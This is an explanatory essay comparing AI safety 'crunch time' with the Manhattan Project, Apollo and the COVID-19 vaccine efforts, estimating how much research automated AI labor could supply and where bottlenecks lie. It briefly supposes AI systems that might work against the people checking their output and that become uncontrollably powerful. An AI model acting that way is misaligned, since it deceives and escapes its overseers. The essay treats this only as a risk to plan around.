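# Whether AI research labor makes AI safety's crunch time unlike past crash programs

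## What is the comparison with past crash programs, and how could AI labor break it?

A crash program is a large, urgent effort to solve a technical problem before a deadline. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. People who expect AI systems to overtake human experts have borrowed its name for two different proposals. One is a race to build the technology. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can do). *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites this recommendation as a sign that the government may want more control over AI development. The other proposal is an effort to make the technology safe. The Foundation for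 American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) called for such an effort.

The forum post *Manhattan project for aligned AI* describes a crash program for AI safety staffed by human researchers. In its scenario, leading scientists recognize the danger only when AGI is months or a few years away. A project then starts with tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, dozens of the best AI scientists and many assistants. Its task is to build "aligned" AGI, meaning AGI whose goals fit what people want. The author thinks even 40 highly motivated, well-funded top scientists probably could not finish in a few years, because the field has no adequate roadmap and conceptual work is hard to divide among many people.

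That doubt is about people, but by the time AGI is months away, AI systems may be doing much of the research. The number of human scientists may then be a poor guide to what a project can get done.

### Crunch time

Ajeya Cotra described the period in which this would matter in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (80,000 Hours, 2026). They recorded it in October 2025, when Cotra was a senior advisor at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that funds AI safety research. She has since joined METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own.

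In Cotra's account, crunch time begins when AI has fully or almost fully automated research and development at the leading AI company, or perhaps at all of them. Progress that people would have expected to take 10, 20 or 30 years might then take a year or two, or even six months. The systems may not be very dangerous at first, but they are on the way to abilities that nobody could control. The window is the calendar time left before they get there. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Cotra speaks of a window of 6, 12 or 18 months at one point and of 12 months, two years or six years at another, and her default case is about 12 months.

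Automation and acceleration are separate claims. Redwood Research, a safety research group, defines full automation as AI that can advance AI progress without human help, at a rate at least comparable to the rate with human labor. A system could meet that standard without being faster than the people it replaced, but Cotra's crunch time also requires acceleration.

She wants people to use the window to redirect AI labor away from making AI more powerful and toward alignment, defenses against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and tools that help people reason and negotiate. She says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have some version of this in their public safety plans. For it to work, she says, there has to be a period when AI is capable enough to change safety research greatly but not yet uncontrollably powerful. People have to be able to notice that period approaching, and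 it has to last at least six months or a year by default, without any drastic slowdown. If AI crossed some threshold of generality and became superintelligent within days or weeks, nobody would have time to redirect AI labor.

The order in which AI systems gain abilities also matters, because they might become superb at AI research while remaining poor at everything else, including safety research. Wiblin objected that a system which can only make the next model learn more efficiently is not very troubling in itself, since it cannot take over or invent weapons. Cotra answered that such narrow systems could still find, through something close to blind search, a training method that very quickly produces a dangerous general system. People would then have spent months in what looked like crunch time without any AI labor they could use for protection. She is somewhat reassured that much of safety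 research resembles ordinary machine-learning research, and that her friends who get big speed-ups from AI are safety researchers. She worries more about moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design, although AI systems that are good at AI research could also work on making AI better in those areas.

Even then, somebody has to assign the labor to safety. Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail at this step, because a company with the AI equivalent of 100,000 very smart people might put only 100 of them on safety.

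In the interview, she expected AI to beat the best human experts at all computer-based work in the early 2030s. Her expectations have since moved, and early in 2026 she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software engineering forecasts she had made that January already felt much too conservative.

### How much research fits in a month

The comparison with past crash programs starts from how much one of them achieved in a given number of months, with excellent people and a great deal of money. Crunch time may last about as long, or less. By this reasoning, it allows a similar amount of progress at most, and any safety research beyond that has to happen beforehand.

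The conclusion needs one more premise, which usually stays out of sight: that a month holds a roughly fixed amount of research. As long as people do all the work, this is close enough to true for planning. A rich project can hire more scientists and ask for longer hours, but able scientists are scarce and nobody can make them think ten times faster. With automated researchers (AI systems that carry out research a human would otherwise do) the premise becomes an open question, because

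research done in the window = months in the window × research per month

and AI labor could raise the second factor. Suppose a past program took 36 months and the window lasts 12. At the old rate the window holds a third of the program. At three times the old rate it holds all of it, and at thirty times it holds ten such programs. Cotra's figures imply rates of this order for research that makes AI more powerful, since ten years of progress in two years is a fivefold speed-up and thirty years in six months is a sixtyfold one. Those are conjectures, though, and safety research could speed up by more or by less.

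The reply is that research needs more than thinking. Experiments take computing power and time, and factories have to make equipment. People have to check what the AI systems produce, unless they are willing to trust systems that might be working against them. If these inputs don't speed up, the extra labor has to wait for them. Cotra accepts much of this. She says AI could help work out what kind of agreement would suit both the United States and China, but people from both countries would probably still have to meet, discuss it and ratify it. She also expects a limit in purely theoretical work. If 100 AI systems work on a deep problem in parallel, one of them has to find the first step before any can look for the second, and the solution may take three or four steps.

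Both sides can accept that AI labor will be plentiful, but they disagree about how much research speeds up when labor grows and the other inputs do not.

### Copies, speed, labor and progress

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from similar figures that measure different things. "Thirty times" might refer to the number of automated researchers running at once, the speed of each one, their total output, or the pace of research progress. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, distinguishes these quantities. It defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI system that a company could run, on 5% of its computing budget, in 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. A "superhuman AI researcher" meets the same thresholds for all of AI research.

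| Quantity | What it measures | Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | Automated researchers at work at once, relative to the human staff | 30× | 30× |
| Serial speed | How fast one automated researcher works compared with one human | 30× | 30× |
| Total research labor | Copies multiplied by serial speed | 900× (coding only) | 900× |
| Progress multiplier | How many times faster research advances than with human labor alone | 5× | 25× |

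The 900-fold increase in labor is a simple multiplication that ignores quality, even though each copy works at the level of the best human, not the average one. The multipliers for pace are the forecasters' own estimates. A multiplier of 5 means that one week with AI brings as much progress as five weeks without it. The forecasters apply it only to algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of turning computing power into capable AI, and they rule out any large growth in computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgment, and they published a revised model in December 2025. The forecast is still useful as an illustration, because it pairs a 900-fold increase in labor with a 25-fold increase in pace, even when the AI system can do the entire job.

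Doubling the number of AI copies adds as much total labor as doubling their speed, but the two are not interchangeable. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives an example of 30,000 expert-level AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. In a year, they would do 900,000 researcher-years of work, where a researcher-year is what one skilled human researcher does in a year. So would 900,000 systems at human speed. Either workforce could handle a job that splits into thousands of independent pieces. But if a problem needs ten insights in succession, each of which takes a person a month, the fast systems could solve it in about ten days, while the human-speed systems would need ten months. Adding another million human-speed systems would hardly help, because each insight depends on the one before it.

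The same essay cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for software improvements) might bring 1,000 times more copies but only four times the thinking speed, along with greater ability. If so, most of the extra labor would come from additional copies, which help less than speed does with work that has to happen in sequence.

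### Amdahl's law

A formula from computer engineering connects the speed-up of some tasks with the speed-up of the whole. It goes back to an argument that Gene Amdahl presented in 1967 about the limits of computers with many processors. Let a project take one unit of time with human labor alone. AI accelerates a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, so that share now takes *p*/*s*. The rest, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before. Dividing the old time by the new gives

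speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, then *p* = 0.8 and *s* = 10. The project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its original time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. If AI made that 80% instantaneous, the remaining 20% would still take as long as before, and the project would go 5 times faster. For a hundredfold speed-up, AI would have to accelerate at least 99% of the work.

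Amdahl's law helps explain why enormous gains at one task can mean modest gains overall. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that their superhuman coder speeds up coding about a hundredfold, but they expect research as a whole to speed up much less, because researchers still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Coding would have to take up about 81% of research time before the speedup for Amdahl's law alone to give their multiplier of 5.

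Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, but researchers can change the list. John Gustafson similarly argued in 1988 that people who get a more powerful computer tend to give it a bigger problem, which makes the gain from parallel work much larger than Amdahl's formula suggests. In research, AI might also pick better tasks. *AI 2027* describes a hypothetical system that is no help in running experiments, which take up half of researchers' time, but is far better than any human at choosing them. Amdahl's law would cap the gain at a factor of 2, but progress could more than double if the chosen experiments were good enough.

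Steve Newman found this unconvincing in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He argued that AI research also includes cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and many other activities, and that better choices in one do not make up for delays in the rest. He also expected AI to become good at choosing experiments well after it becomes good at carrying them out. The forecast eventually reaches speed-ups of 2,000 times, which are possible only if almost none of the work resists automation.

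Part of the dispute was about definitions. Commenters told Newman that a "superhuman AI researcher" is meant to be good at nearly everything the work involves, so *p* is close to 1 by definition and the question is how long it takes to build one. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he conceded that he had misread the model on this. He still found the very high speed-ups hard to believe, but said his intuition might be wrong.

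### What to do now and what to leave for later

Funders, companies and governments have to decide what to prepare before crunch time and what to leave for it. That depends heavily on how much research can be done in a month of crunch time. If the comparison with past programs is sound, most of the safety research has to be finished or well advanced when crunch time begins. But if AI labor multiplies research many times over, human effort today is better spent on the work AI will be least able to speed up.

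Cotra leans toward the latter view. She advises asking where the AI systems of that time will be at the greatest comparative disadvantage, and her examples are things with long lead times, such as stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines. Another example is public familiarity with an idea such as a US–China treaty to slow AI down, since she thinks it takes years for such an idea to become one that decision-makers would turn to. She would also shift philanthropic spending toward AI labor. At the time of the interview, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money paid human salaries, and she could imagine most of it going to AI labor within a few years. However, the leading company might keep its best systems to itself, or computing power might become too expensive for outsiders. A foundation could hedge against this by owning chips or shares in the companies that make them.

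IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes a government policy close to Cotra's redirection. Officials would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would push resources from that research into wider use of existing AI, or into work on safety and societal resilience.

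Funders can do harm by either underestimating or overestimating how much AI will speed up research. If they pay people for five years to do what automated researchers could later do in a week, they have wasted the money and may have neglected a stockpile that no AI system could build in time. If they leave the research for crunch time and AI only doubles its pace, they get two years' worth of research in a 12-month window and cannot recover the years they spent waiting.

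## What set the pace of past crash programs?

Extra research labor shortens a project only when people are waiting for researchers to work something out. The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Moon landings and the COVID-19 vaccines of 2020 are documented well enough to show roughly how often that happened. Research and design, building, testing and decision-making overlapped in each program, so dividing up the calendar doesn't show which of them held it up. It helps to ask whether each program would have finished sooner with ten times the research labor and everything else unchanged.

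### People and money in the Manhattan Project

President Roosevelt approved research on uranium in October 1939, after Albert Einstein wrote to him that a bomb might be possible. The US Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942, and the project grew from almost nothing to 125,310 employees in June 1944, a figure the historian Alex Wellerstein found in a once-secret personnel report. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. Because workers kept leaving, *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the project at some point before the war ended.

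Very few Manhattan Project workers designed bombs. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that did this work, and its related sites had a couple of thousand people at most, by Wellerstein's reading of the report. The construction camp at Hanford in Washington State housed 50,000 at its peak, according to the US Department of Energy. Hanford made plutonium, and the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. These two fissile materials could sustain an explosive chain reaction.

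Spending was just as lopsided. The figures below cover spending through the end of 1945 and come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which took them from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson.

| Where the money went | Millions of 1945 dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium plants at Oak Ridge | 1,005 | 53% |
| Plutonium production at Hanford | 390 | 21% |
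| Headquarters and utilities at Oak Ridge | 156 | 8% |
| Raw materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development elsewhere | 70 | 4% |
| Everything else | 91 | 5% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

Wellerstein (2013) points out in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80% of the project's money went to the plants that made fissile material. He argues that the bomb was more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress much the same in 1945, saying that scientists were essential to the bomb but could not have made it alone.

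The research labor can also be roughly estimated from the accounts, though the result is a calculation, not a published figure. Los Alamos, the research done elsewhere and the Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge together cost about $171 million. According to the Manhattan District's history of its personnel, salaries above $9,000 a year needed approval from the Under Secretary of War and the project's commander, so most researchers presumably earned less. With assistants, equipment and a share of the buildings, one researcher might have cost $10,000 to $30,000 a year. At that rate, $171 million would pay for about 6,000 to 17,000 researcher-years. Over three years, that means 2,000 to 6,000 researchers at a time, or at most one employee in twenty at the project's peak. The true figure could be higher, because the engineers who designed the plants are mostly counted in the plants' own budgets.

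### Three years to decide, two and a half to build

The American atomic bomb program took more than three years to get from its first approval to a full commitment. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's official history, follows the decisions through 1942. In May, the scientific leaders could not tell which of four ways of making fissile material would work best, so they recommended pursuing all four. Over the summer, the colonel in charge put off buying the Tennessee site while he studied it further. General Leslie Groves replaced him in September and moved to buy the site within two days. Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on December 28.

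More researchers could have helped in this period, because the hesitation came partly from ignorance. But some of the missing knowledge depended on material that nobody had. To find out whether uranium-235 would work in a bomb, physicists needed enriched samples, which required working equipment for separating uranium isotopes.

Once Roosevelt approved the plants, construction set most of the schedule. Workers broke ground in February 1943 for Y-12, a plant that separated uranium with giant magnets, and Groves wanted its first unit running by July. Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets. Trial runs began in October. The vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the coils, so Groves shut the unit down in December. The first four units did not run together until April 1944,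 four months late.

Groves had accepted the risk of such trouble to save time when he froze the designs before the research was finished and skipped the usual pilot plants. With ten times the researchers, he might have had better designs by then, but the engineers would probably still have learned about the sediment only by running the machines.

Research is more likely to have been the bottleneck at K-25, the other big uranium plant. It pumped uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules crossed slightly more easily. The buildings went up before anyone knew how to make a good enough barrier, and early in 1944 there still wasn't one. Groves ordered a crash program to find it. More chemists and metallurgists might well have found it sooner, although they would have had to manufacture and test each candidate.

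Another delay came from poor communication between the Navy and the bomb project. The physicist Philip Abelson was separating uranium for the Navy by a simpler method, which the project's leaders had considered in 1942 and judged too slow. Roosevelt had kept the Navy out of the project, and Groves had lost track of Abelson's progress until Oppenheimer wrote to him in April 1944. Groves then gave a contractor 90 days to get a much larger version running at Oak Ridge.

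In December 1942, Vannevar Bush, head of the government's wartime science office, told Roosevelt that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945 but probably not sooner. His estimate was off by only a few weeks, despite several serious scientific surprises after he made it. If research had set the pace, those surprises should have moved the date much further.

The atomic bomb's designers always expected to wait for the plants that made its fissile material. When Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, people expected the material within two years. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* describes the laboratory's task as having a design ready before the material arrived. The laboratory succeeded with the uranium bomb, whose design work ended in February 1945 according to *Final Bomb Design*, a history of the project's last stage. The bomb was dropped on Hiroshima on August 6, after Oak Ridge had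 produced enough uranium-235. Ten times as many physicists at Los Alamos could have finished the uranium design earlier, but it would still have had to wait for the uranium.

### The plutonium bomb of 1944

The plutonium bomb did come to depend on research. Los Alamos had planned to use the same "gun" design for uranium and plutonium, in which a charge would fire one piece of fissile material into another to form a mass large enough to explode. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium left for long in a reactor would pick up an extra neutron and turn partly into plutonium-240. The chain reaction could then start too early and melt the two pieces before they came together. Measurements at Oak Ridge confirmed in 1944 that reactor-made plutonium contained this isotope, and on July 17 the project gave up the plutonium gun. Hanford would cost $390 million, and nobody yet knew how to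 make a bomb with the plutonium it would produce.

The alternative was implosion, in which explosives all around a ball of plutonium squeeze it until it goes off. The pressure has to be almost perfectly even. The Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project, An Interactive History* says the physicist Seth Neddermeyer had worked on implosion in relative obscurity, because the gun looked simpler and his superior gave implosion a low priority. Late in 1943, the mathematician John von Neumann visited and suggested driving the material inward much faster, which would make the squeeze more even and use less plutonium. His suggestion raised implosion's standing. After the gun failed, Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion. He had an approved design in March 1945, and the test succeeded on July 16, a day short of a year after the project had abandoned the gun.

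Researchers were scarce. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* mentions staff shortages at Los Alamos, particularly of physicists, and James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, sent more scientists in the fall of 1944. The Manhattan District's personnel history records that many scientists demanded more pay than the project thought justified and got it, because the project could not succeed without them. Oak Ridge also ran short of technically trained people. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Army responded in May 1943 by creating a special detachment of soldiers with technical skills, initially 334 men.

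With ten times the research labor, Los Alamos could have pursued both designs seriously from the beginning instead of betting on the gun, and implosion might have been ready by late 1944. But Hanford did not deliver enough plutonium for a test until around the start of June 1945, so an earlier design would have brought the test forward by only about six weeks. The extra researchers would have improved the odds of success more than the speed, since in the summer of 1944 implosion looked unlikely to succeed and might not have worked in time for the war.

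A stronger case for more research concerns the plants. In November 1942 the project dropped one of its four methods, the gas centrifuge, because parts of the prototype kept failing from vibration. Engineers solved such problems after the war, and centrifuges now do nearly all of the world's uranium enrichment with a small fraction of the electricity that K-25's method needed. Better early research might have led to a smaller plant and a shorter wait. Construction's share of the budget doesn't rule this out, because it reflects the methods known at the time.

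### Apollo

President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing on May 25, 1961, and Apollo 11 landed on July 20, 1969. NASA told Congress in 1973 that the program had cost $25.4 billion. It puts the peak workforce at about 400,000, most of them employed by contractors. If the average workforce was half the peak, the program used about 200,000 × 8 = 1.6 million person-years. If scientists and engineers made up 10% to 25% of that, they contributed 160,000 to 400,000 researcher-years. Both the average and the share are assumptions, and many of those engineers supervised production or ran tests. Still, Apollo probably used at least ten times as much research labor as the Manhattan Project.

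NASA spent more than a year deciding how to get to the Moon. Its engineers could send one huge rocket directly, assemble a ship in Earth orbit, or leave the main ship in lunar orbit and send down a small lander. The agency announced the third plan in July 1962, and President Kennedy's science adviser kept disputing it into the fall. Faster analysis could have shortened this argument, but NASA's centers also preferred different plans and had to agree on one.

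Testing took much longer. The F-1 engines of the Saturn V rocket tended to burn unevenly, which could destroy an engine in less than a second. Engineers could not work out how to prevent this from the theory of the day, so they set off small bombs inside running engines and kept changing the part that sprayed in the fuel until the flame steadied on its own. This took about 2,000 full-scale firings between 1962 and 1965. With today's understanding of combustion, they might have needed far fewer, so better theory can replace some of the testing. But more people working with the theory of 1962 would mostly have come up with more designs to test.

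NASA saved a good deal of time by changing how it tested. In late 1963, George Mueller, who had just taken over human spaceflight, decided to fly the Saturn V with all its stages live from the first launch, instead of adding them one at a time, as cautious practice called for. The rocket first flew in November 1967, and its third flight carried astronauts around the Moon in December 1968. They went without a lander because it wasn't ready.

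Software was the clearest case of intellectual work holding up Apollo. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had to write programs for a spacecraft computer with very little memory, and by 1966 they were far enough behind to threaten the schedule. The effort eventually took about 1,400 person-years, with 350 people at its peak. Ten times the labor would probably have helped if it came as faster programmers, but hiring ten times as many people to write programs for the same small memory might have made things worse.

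In January 1967, a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts, and the first Apollo crew did not fly until October 1968. Engineers used those 20 months to redesign the hatch, remove flammable materials and repeat the tests. Faster design work would have shortened the delay somewhat, but NASA also had to rebuild the spacecraft and convince itself that it was safe. Of the three programs, Apollo probably had the most to gain from additional research labor, because so many of its staff were engineers solving technical problems. With more of that labor, it might have finished a year or two sooner, though nobody can know.

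### The COVID-19 vaccines

Design can take up only a small part of a crash program, as it did with Moderna's coronavirus vaccine. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus around January 10, 2020. By January 13, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the sequence of the vaccine's messenger RNA, the molecule that tells the body's cells which viral protein to make. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the vaccine 340 days later, on December 18.

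| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the sequence | January 10 to 13 | 3 |
| Making and checking the first doses | January 13 to March 16 | 63 |
| Early trials and preparation for the large one | March 16 to July 27 | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the first efficacy result | July 27 to November 16 | 112 |
| More follow-up, application and FDA decision | November 16 to December 18 | 32 |

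Cleverer designers could not have made the large trial much faster. Its 30,000 volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and Moderna counted infections only from two weeks after the second dose. It then had to wait until enough volunteers caught the virus in daily life. The first result rested on 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group. The FDA also wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose. Researchers could have measured efficacy sooner by deliberately infecting volunteers, but that was an ethical choice and needed no additional research labor.

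Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced on May 15, 2020, saved time mostly in manufacturing. It paid companies to build production lines and make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Its budget started at about $10 billion and reached about $18 billion by October. The goal was 300 million doses by January 2021. By the end of that month, companies had released about 64 million, according to the US Government Accountability Office. Factories needed equipment, raw materials and trained staff that were all in short supply.

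No single payroll covered this work, so its staff numbers are the least certain of the three. Moderna had about 830 employees at the start of 2020 and 1,300 at the end. Warp Speed backed vaccines from six companies or partnerships. If each had 500 to 2,000 people working on research, development and trial design for a year, the total would be 3,000 to 12,000 researcher-years. This estimate is little better than a guess, and it leaves out the nurses and doctors at the trial sites.

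It also leaves out the research that made a three-day design possible. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to modify messenger RNA so that the body tolerates it better. Other scientists studying related coronaviruses had worked out how to hold the key protein in the right shape. Without those results, Moderna would have had no reliable template, and the design could have taken years.

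### What ten times the research labor would have changed

The estimates in the table are rough calculations based on the assumptions given above, and the last row is a judgment.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | COVID-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | August 1942 to August 1945 | May 1961 to July 1969 | January to December 2020 |
| Peak staff | 125,310 | About 400,000 | No overall count |
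| Cost at the time | $1.9 billion through 1945 | $25.4 billion | About $18 billion |
| Researchers at one time (estimate) | 2,000–6,000 | 20,000–50,000 on average | 3,000–12,000 |
| Researcher-years (estimate) | 6,000–17,000 | 160,000–400,000 | 3,000–12,000 |
| Research and design | Bomb designs, spring 1943 to March 1945 | Heaviest in the first five years | 3 days for Moderna's sequence |
| Building | From early 1943 to the end | From 1962 to the end | From January 2020 into 2021 |
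| Testing | Plants from October 1943, bomb in July 1945 | Engines from the start, crews from October 1968 | Trials from March to November 2020 |
| Deciding | October 1939 to December 1942 | More than a year to choose a route | 18 days from application to authorization |
| Time saved by ten times the research labor | Weeks to months | Perhaps a year or two | Days to weeks |

Amdahl's law helps explain these savings. Suppose, generously, that everything in Apollo was waiting for design work for a third of the program's 98 months. Doing that work ten times faster would have cut the program to about 69 months, a speed-up of 1.4. For Moderna's vaccine, instant sequence design would have saved three days out of nearly a year. The hypothetical workforce of 30,000 fast AI systems would do 900,000 researcher-years of work in a year, more than twice the highest estimate for Apollo. Even with that workforce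 in 1943, Groves would still have needed the silver, the magnets and the electricity.

This weakens the idea that AI labor simply multiplies what a crash program can do in a month. A project with a thousand times the Manhattan Project's research labor would not get a thousand times as much done, because research labor was a small part of why the original took as long as it did. On this evidence, a planner should expect a large speed-up only in the stretches where people are waiting for an idea or a design, with the next bottleneck appearing soon afterward.

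But the three programs are a biased sample, because governments tend to start a crash program when the main ideas already exist and money can remove the remaining obstacles. Enrico Fermi split uranium atoms in 1934 without recognizing it, and four years passed before chemists in Berlin showed what had happened. More construction could not have made up for the lack of that insight. If AI safety still lacks its basic ideas, as *Manhattan project for aligned AI* holds, it is closer to the physics of 1934 than to Oak Ridge, and additional research labor could matter much more than it did in any of these programs.

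Safety research also doesn't require enriching uranium and may not require a year of human trials. How much faster it can move than the old programs depends on how much of the work is thinking, and on how long experiments and checks take when AI makes thinking abundant.

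## How much research labor could AI supply in a month?

The size of an automated workforce comes from a division:

researcher-equivalents = computing power available to run models ÷ computing power it takes to match one human researcher

A company with 1.2 million researcher-equivalents would get 100,000 researcher-years of work every month. Forecasters can estimate the available computing power fairly well from the number of chips, but the amount needed to match one researcher is much harder to estimate because it depends on AI systems that don't exist yet.

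### From chips to researchers

Tom Davidson, who then studied the pace of AI progress at Open Philanthropy, presented an early version of this calculation in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. A company that has just trained a powerful model can use the same chips to run it. Dividing the training compute by the length of the training run gives the speed of the chips. Dividing that speed by the compute needed for one "forward pass", in which the model produces one token (a word or part of a word), gives the number of passes per second, which was 40 million in Davidson's example.

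The number is so large because training takes so much computation. Learning from one token takes roughly three times as much computation as producing one. If a set of chips took 100 days to train a model on 100 trillion tokens, the same chips could then produce about 35 million tokens a second, assuming they did both jobs equally efficiently.

If one forward pass does as much as a second of an expert's thinking, the chips Davidson considered could do the work of 40 million researchers. But he said the first capable systems might need 1,000 passes to match that second, which would cut the workforce to 40,000. That would still be far more than the hundreds of people who, by his account, were improving the best models at the leading companies.

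Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, worked from prices instead in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI companies to have tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100 by 2027, each costing about $1 an hour. When he wrote, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, so 30 million chips could produce a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, which made the chips' output equivalent to that of nearly 200 million researchers. Setting aside half the chips for experiments left about 100 million.

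This result depends heavily on the assumption that a minute of human thought is equivalent to 100 tokens, which Aschenbrenner offered only as a rough order of magnitude. That is 1.7 tokens a second, near the low end of Davidson's range, where the same chips supply more researchers. If an AI system had to produce 1,000 tokens to match a second of human thought, those chips would supply about 140,000 researchers.

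The first automated researchers could be scarcer still. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, discussed their cost in an interview with 80,000 Hours in February 2025. He thought the first AI system able to replace a research engineer might cost $10 million to $20 million a year to run. He put OpenAI's total computing power at about $500,000 an hour, or $4.4 billion a year. He also guessed that a company automating its own research would spend about a fifth of its computing power on AI workers and most of the rest on experiments. On those figures, OpenAI could have run between 44 and 88 automated engineers. (Greenblatt said that 1,000 of them at $10 million each would cost $100 billion a year. The correct figure is $10 billion, which was still more than twice his estimate for the whole company.)

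### How fast the workforce grows

Such a small workforce could grow quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the number of AI researchers companies could run is growing about 25-fold a year. This is because the computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold each year, and each unit of it can run about 10 times as many equally capable copies as the year before. At that rate, 44 to 88 automated engineers would become 1,100 to 2,200 after one year and 27,000 to 55,000 after two.

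The estimate of 10 comes mainly from prices. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens from GPT-3.5. By early 2025, a million tokens from a faster model that scored better on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04. Competition can also lower prices, so prices are an imperfect guide to efficiency. A company in crunch time might prefer its newest and most expensive model, which would give it fewer but more capable AI researchers.

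When growth is this fast, a monthly average is misleading. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of starting with 100,000 expert-level AI researchers. If their number grew 25-fold over 12 months, they would do about 750,000 researcher-years of work, compared with 100,000 if their number stayed constant. Nearly 60% of that work would come in the last three months, so anyone using this labor to prepare for danger would have relatively little of it at the start.

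MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a more conservative case, in which AI research effort grows fivefold per year once it matches human effort. AI effort that began as the equivalent of the same 100,000 researchers would then supply about 250,000 researcher-years over the 12 months.

### The workforces that forecasters describe

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a fictional company called OpenBrain. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an AI system that is superhuman at coding. Together they are equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times faster than a person. By June the company runs 250,000 copies on 6% of its computing power, uses another 25% for experiments and reaches a progress multiplier of 10. By September it has 300,000 copies of a better system, which surpasses every human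 at AI research and thinks about 50 times faster.

The introduction to Greenblatt's interview describes a smaller workforce, the equivalent of 20,000 top researchers working 50 times faster than humans. The table gives each workforce's output in researcher-years per month, which is the number of copies multiplied by their speed and divided by 12.

| Forecast | Workforce | Researcher-years per month | Progress multiplier |
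|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | 40,000 to 40 million at human speed | 3,300 to 3.3 million | 10, as a real possibility |
| Aschenbrenner, for 2027 | 100 million researcher-equivalents | 8.3 million | 10 |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 20,000 at 50 times human speed | 83,000 | 20, as a median guess |
| *AI 2027*, March 2027 | 50,000 top coders at 30 times human speed | 125,000 (coding only) | 4 |
| *AI 2027*, September 2027 | 300,000 at 50 times human speed | 1.25 million | 50 |

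Except at the low end of Davidson's range, each of these workforces would do more research labor in a month than the Manhattan Project did in three years. But the forecasters disagree about the size of the workforce by a factor of a hundred or more, and those who predict a larger workforce don't reliably predict a larger speed-up. Aschenbrenner forecasts 100 times as much labor as Greenblatt but half the speed-up. Both expect other inputs, especially computing power for experiments, to limit what the labor can achieve.

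The AI systems assumed in these numbers did not yet exist in late 2026. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Millions of these interns would not be equivalent to the workforce in the table, because people would have to define millions of tasks for them.

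*AI 2027* places its first fully automated coders in March 2027, so its timetable has not failed yet either. The scenario relied on METR's finding that the length of the coding tasks AI can complete had been doubling every four months since 2024, and assumed that the doublings would keep getting faster. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. On that estimate, AI has kept up the fast pace of 2024, but the assumed acceleration is not yet visible.

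### A thousand times the labor

Suppose a company has 100,000 automated researchers for six months, each as good as a skilled human and 10 times as fast. They would do 100,000 × 10 × 0.5 = 500,000 researcher-years of work, more than the highest estimate for the whole Apollo program. A human team of 1,000 would do 500 researcher-years in the same time. The company would have a thousand times as much labor, but it should not expect research to speed up by the same factor.

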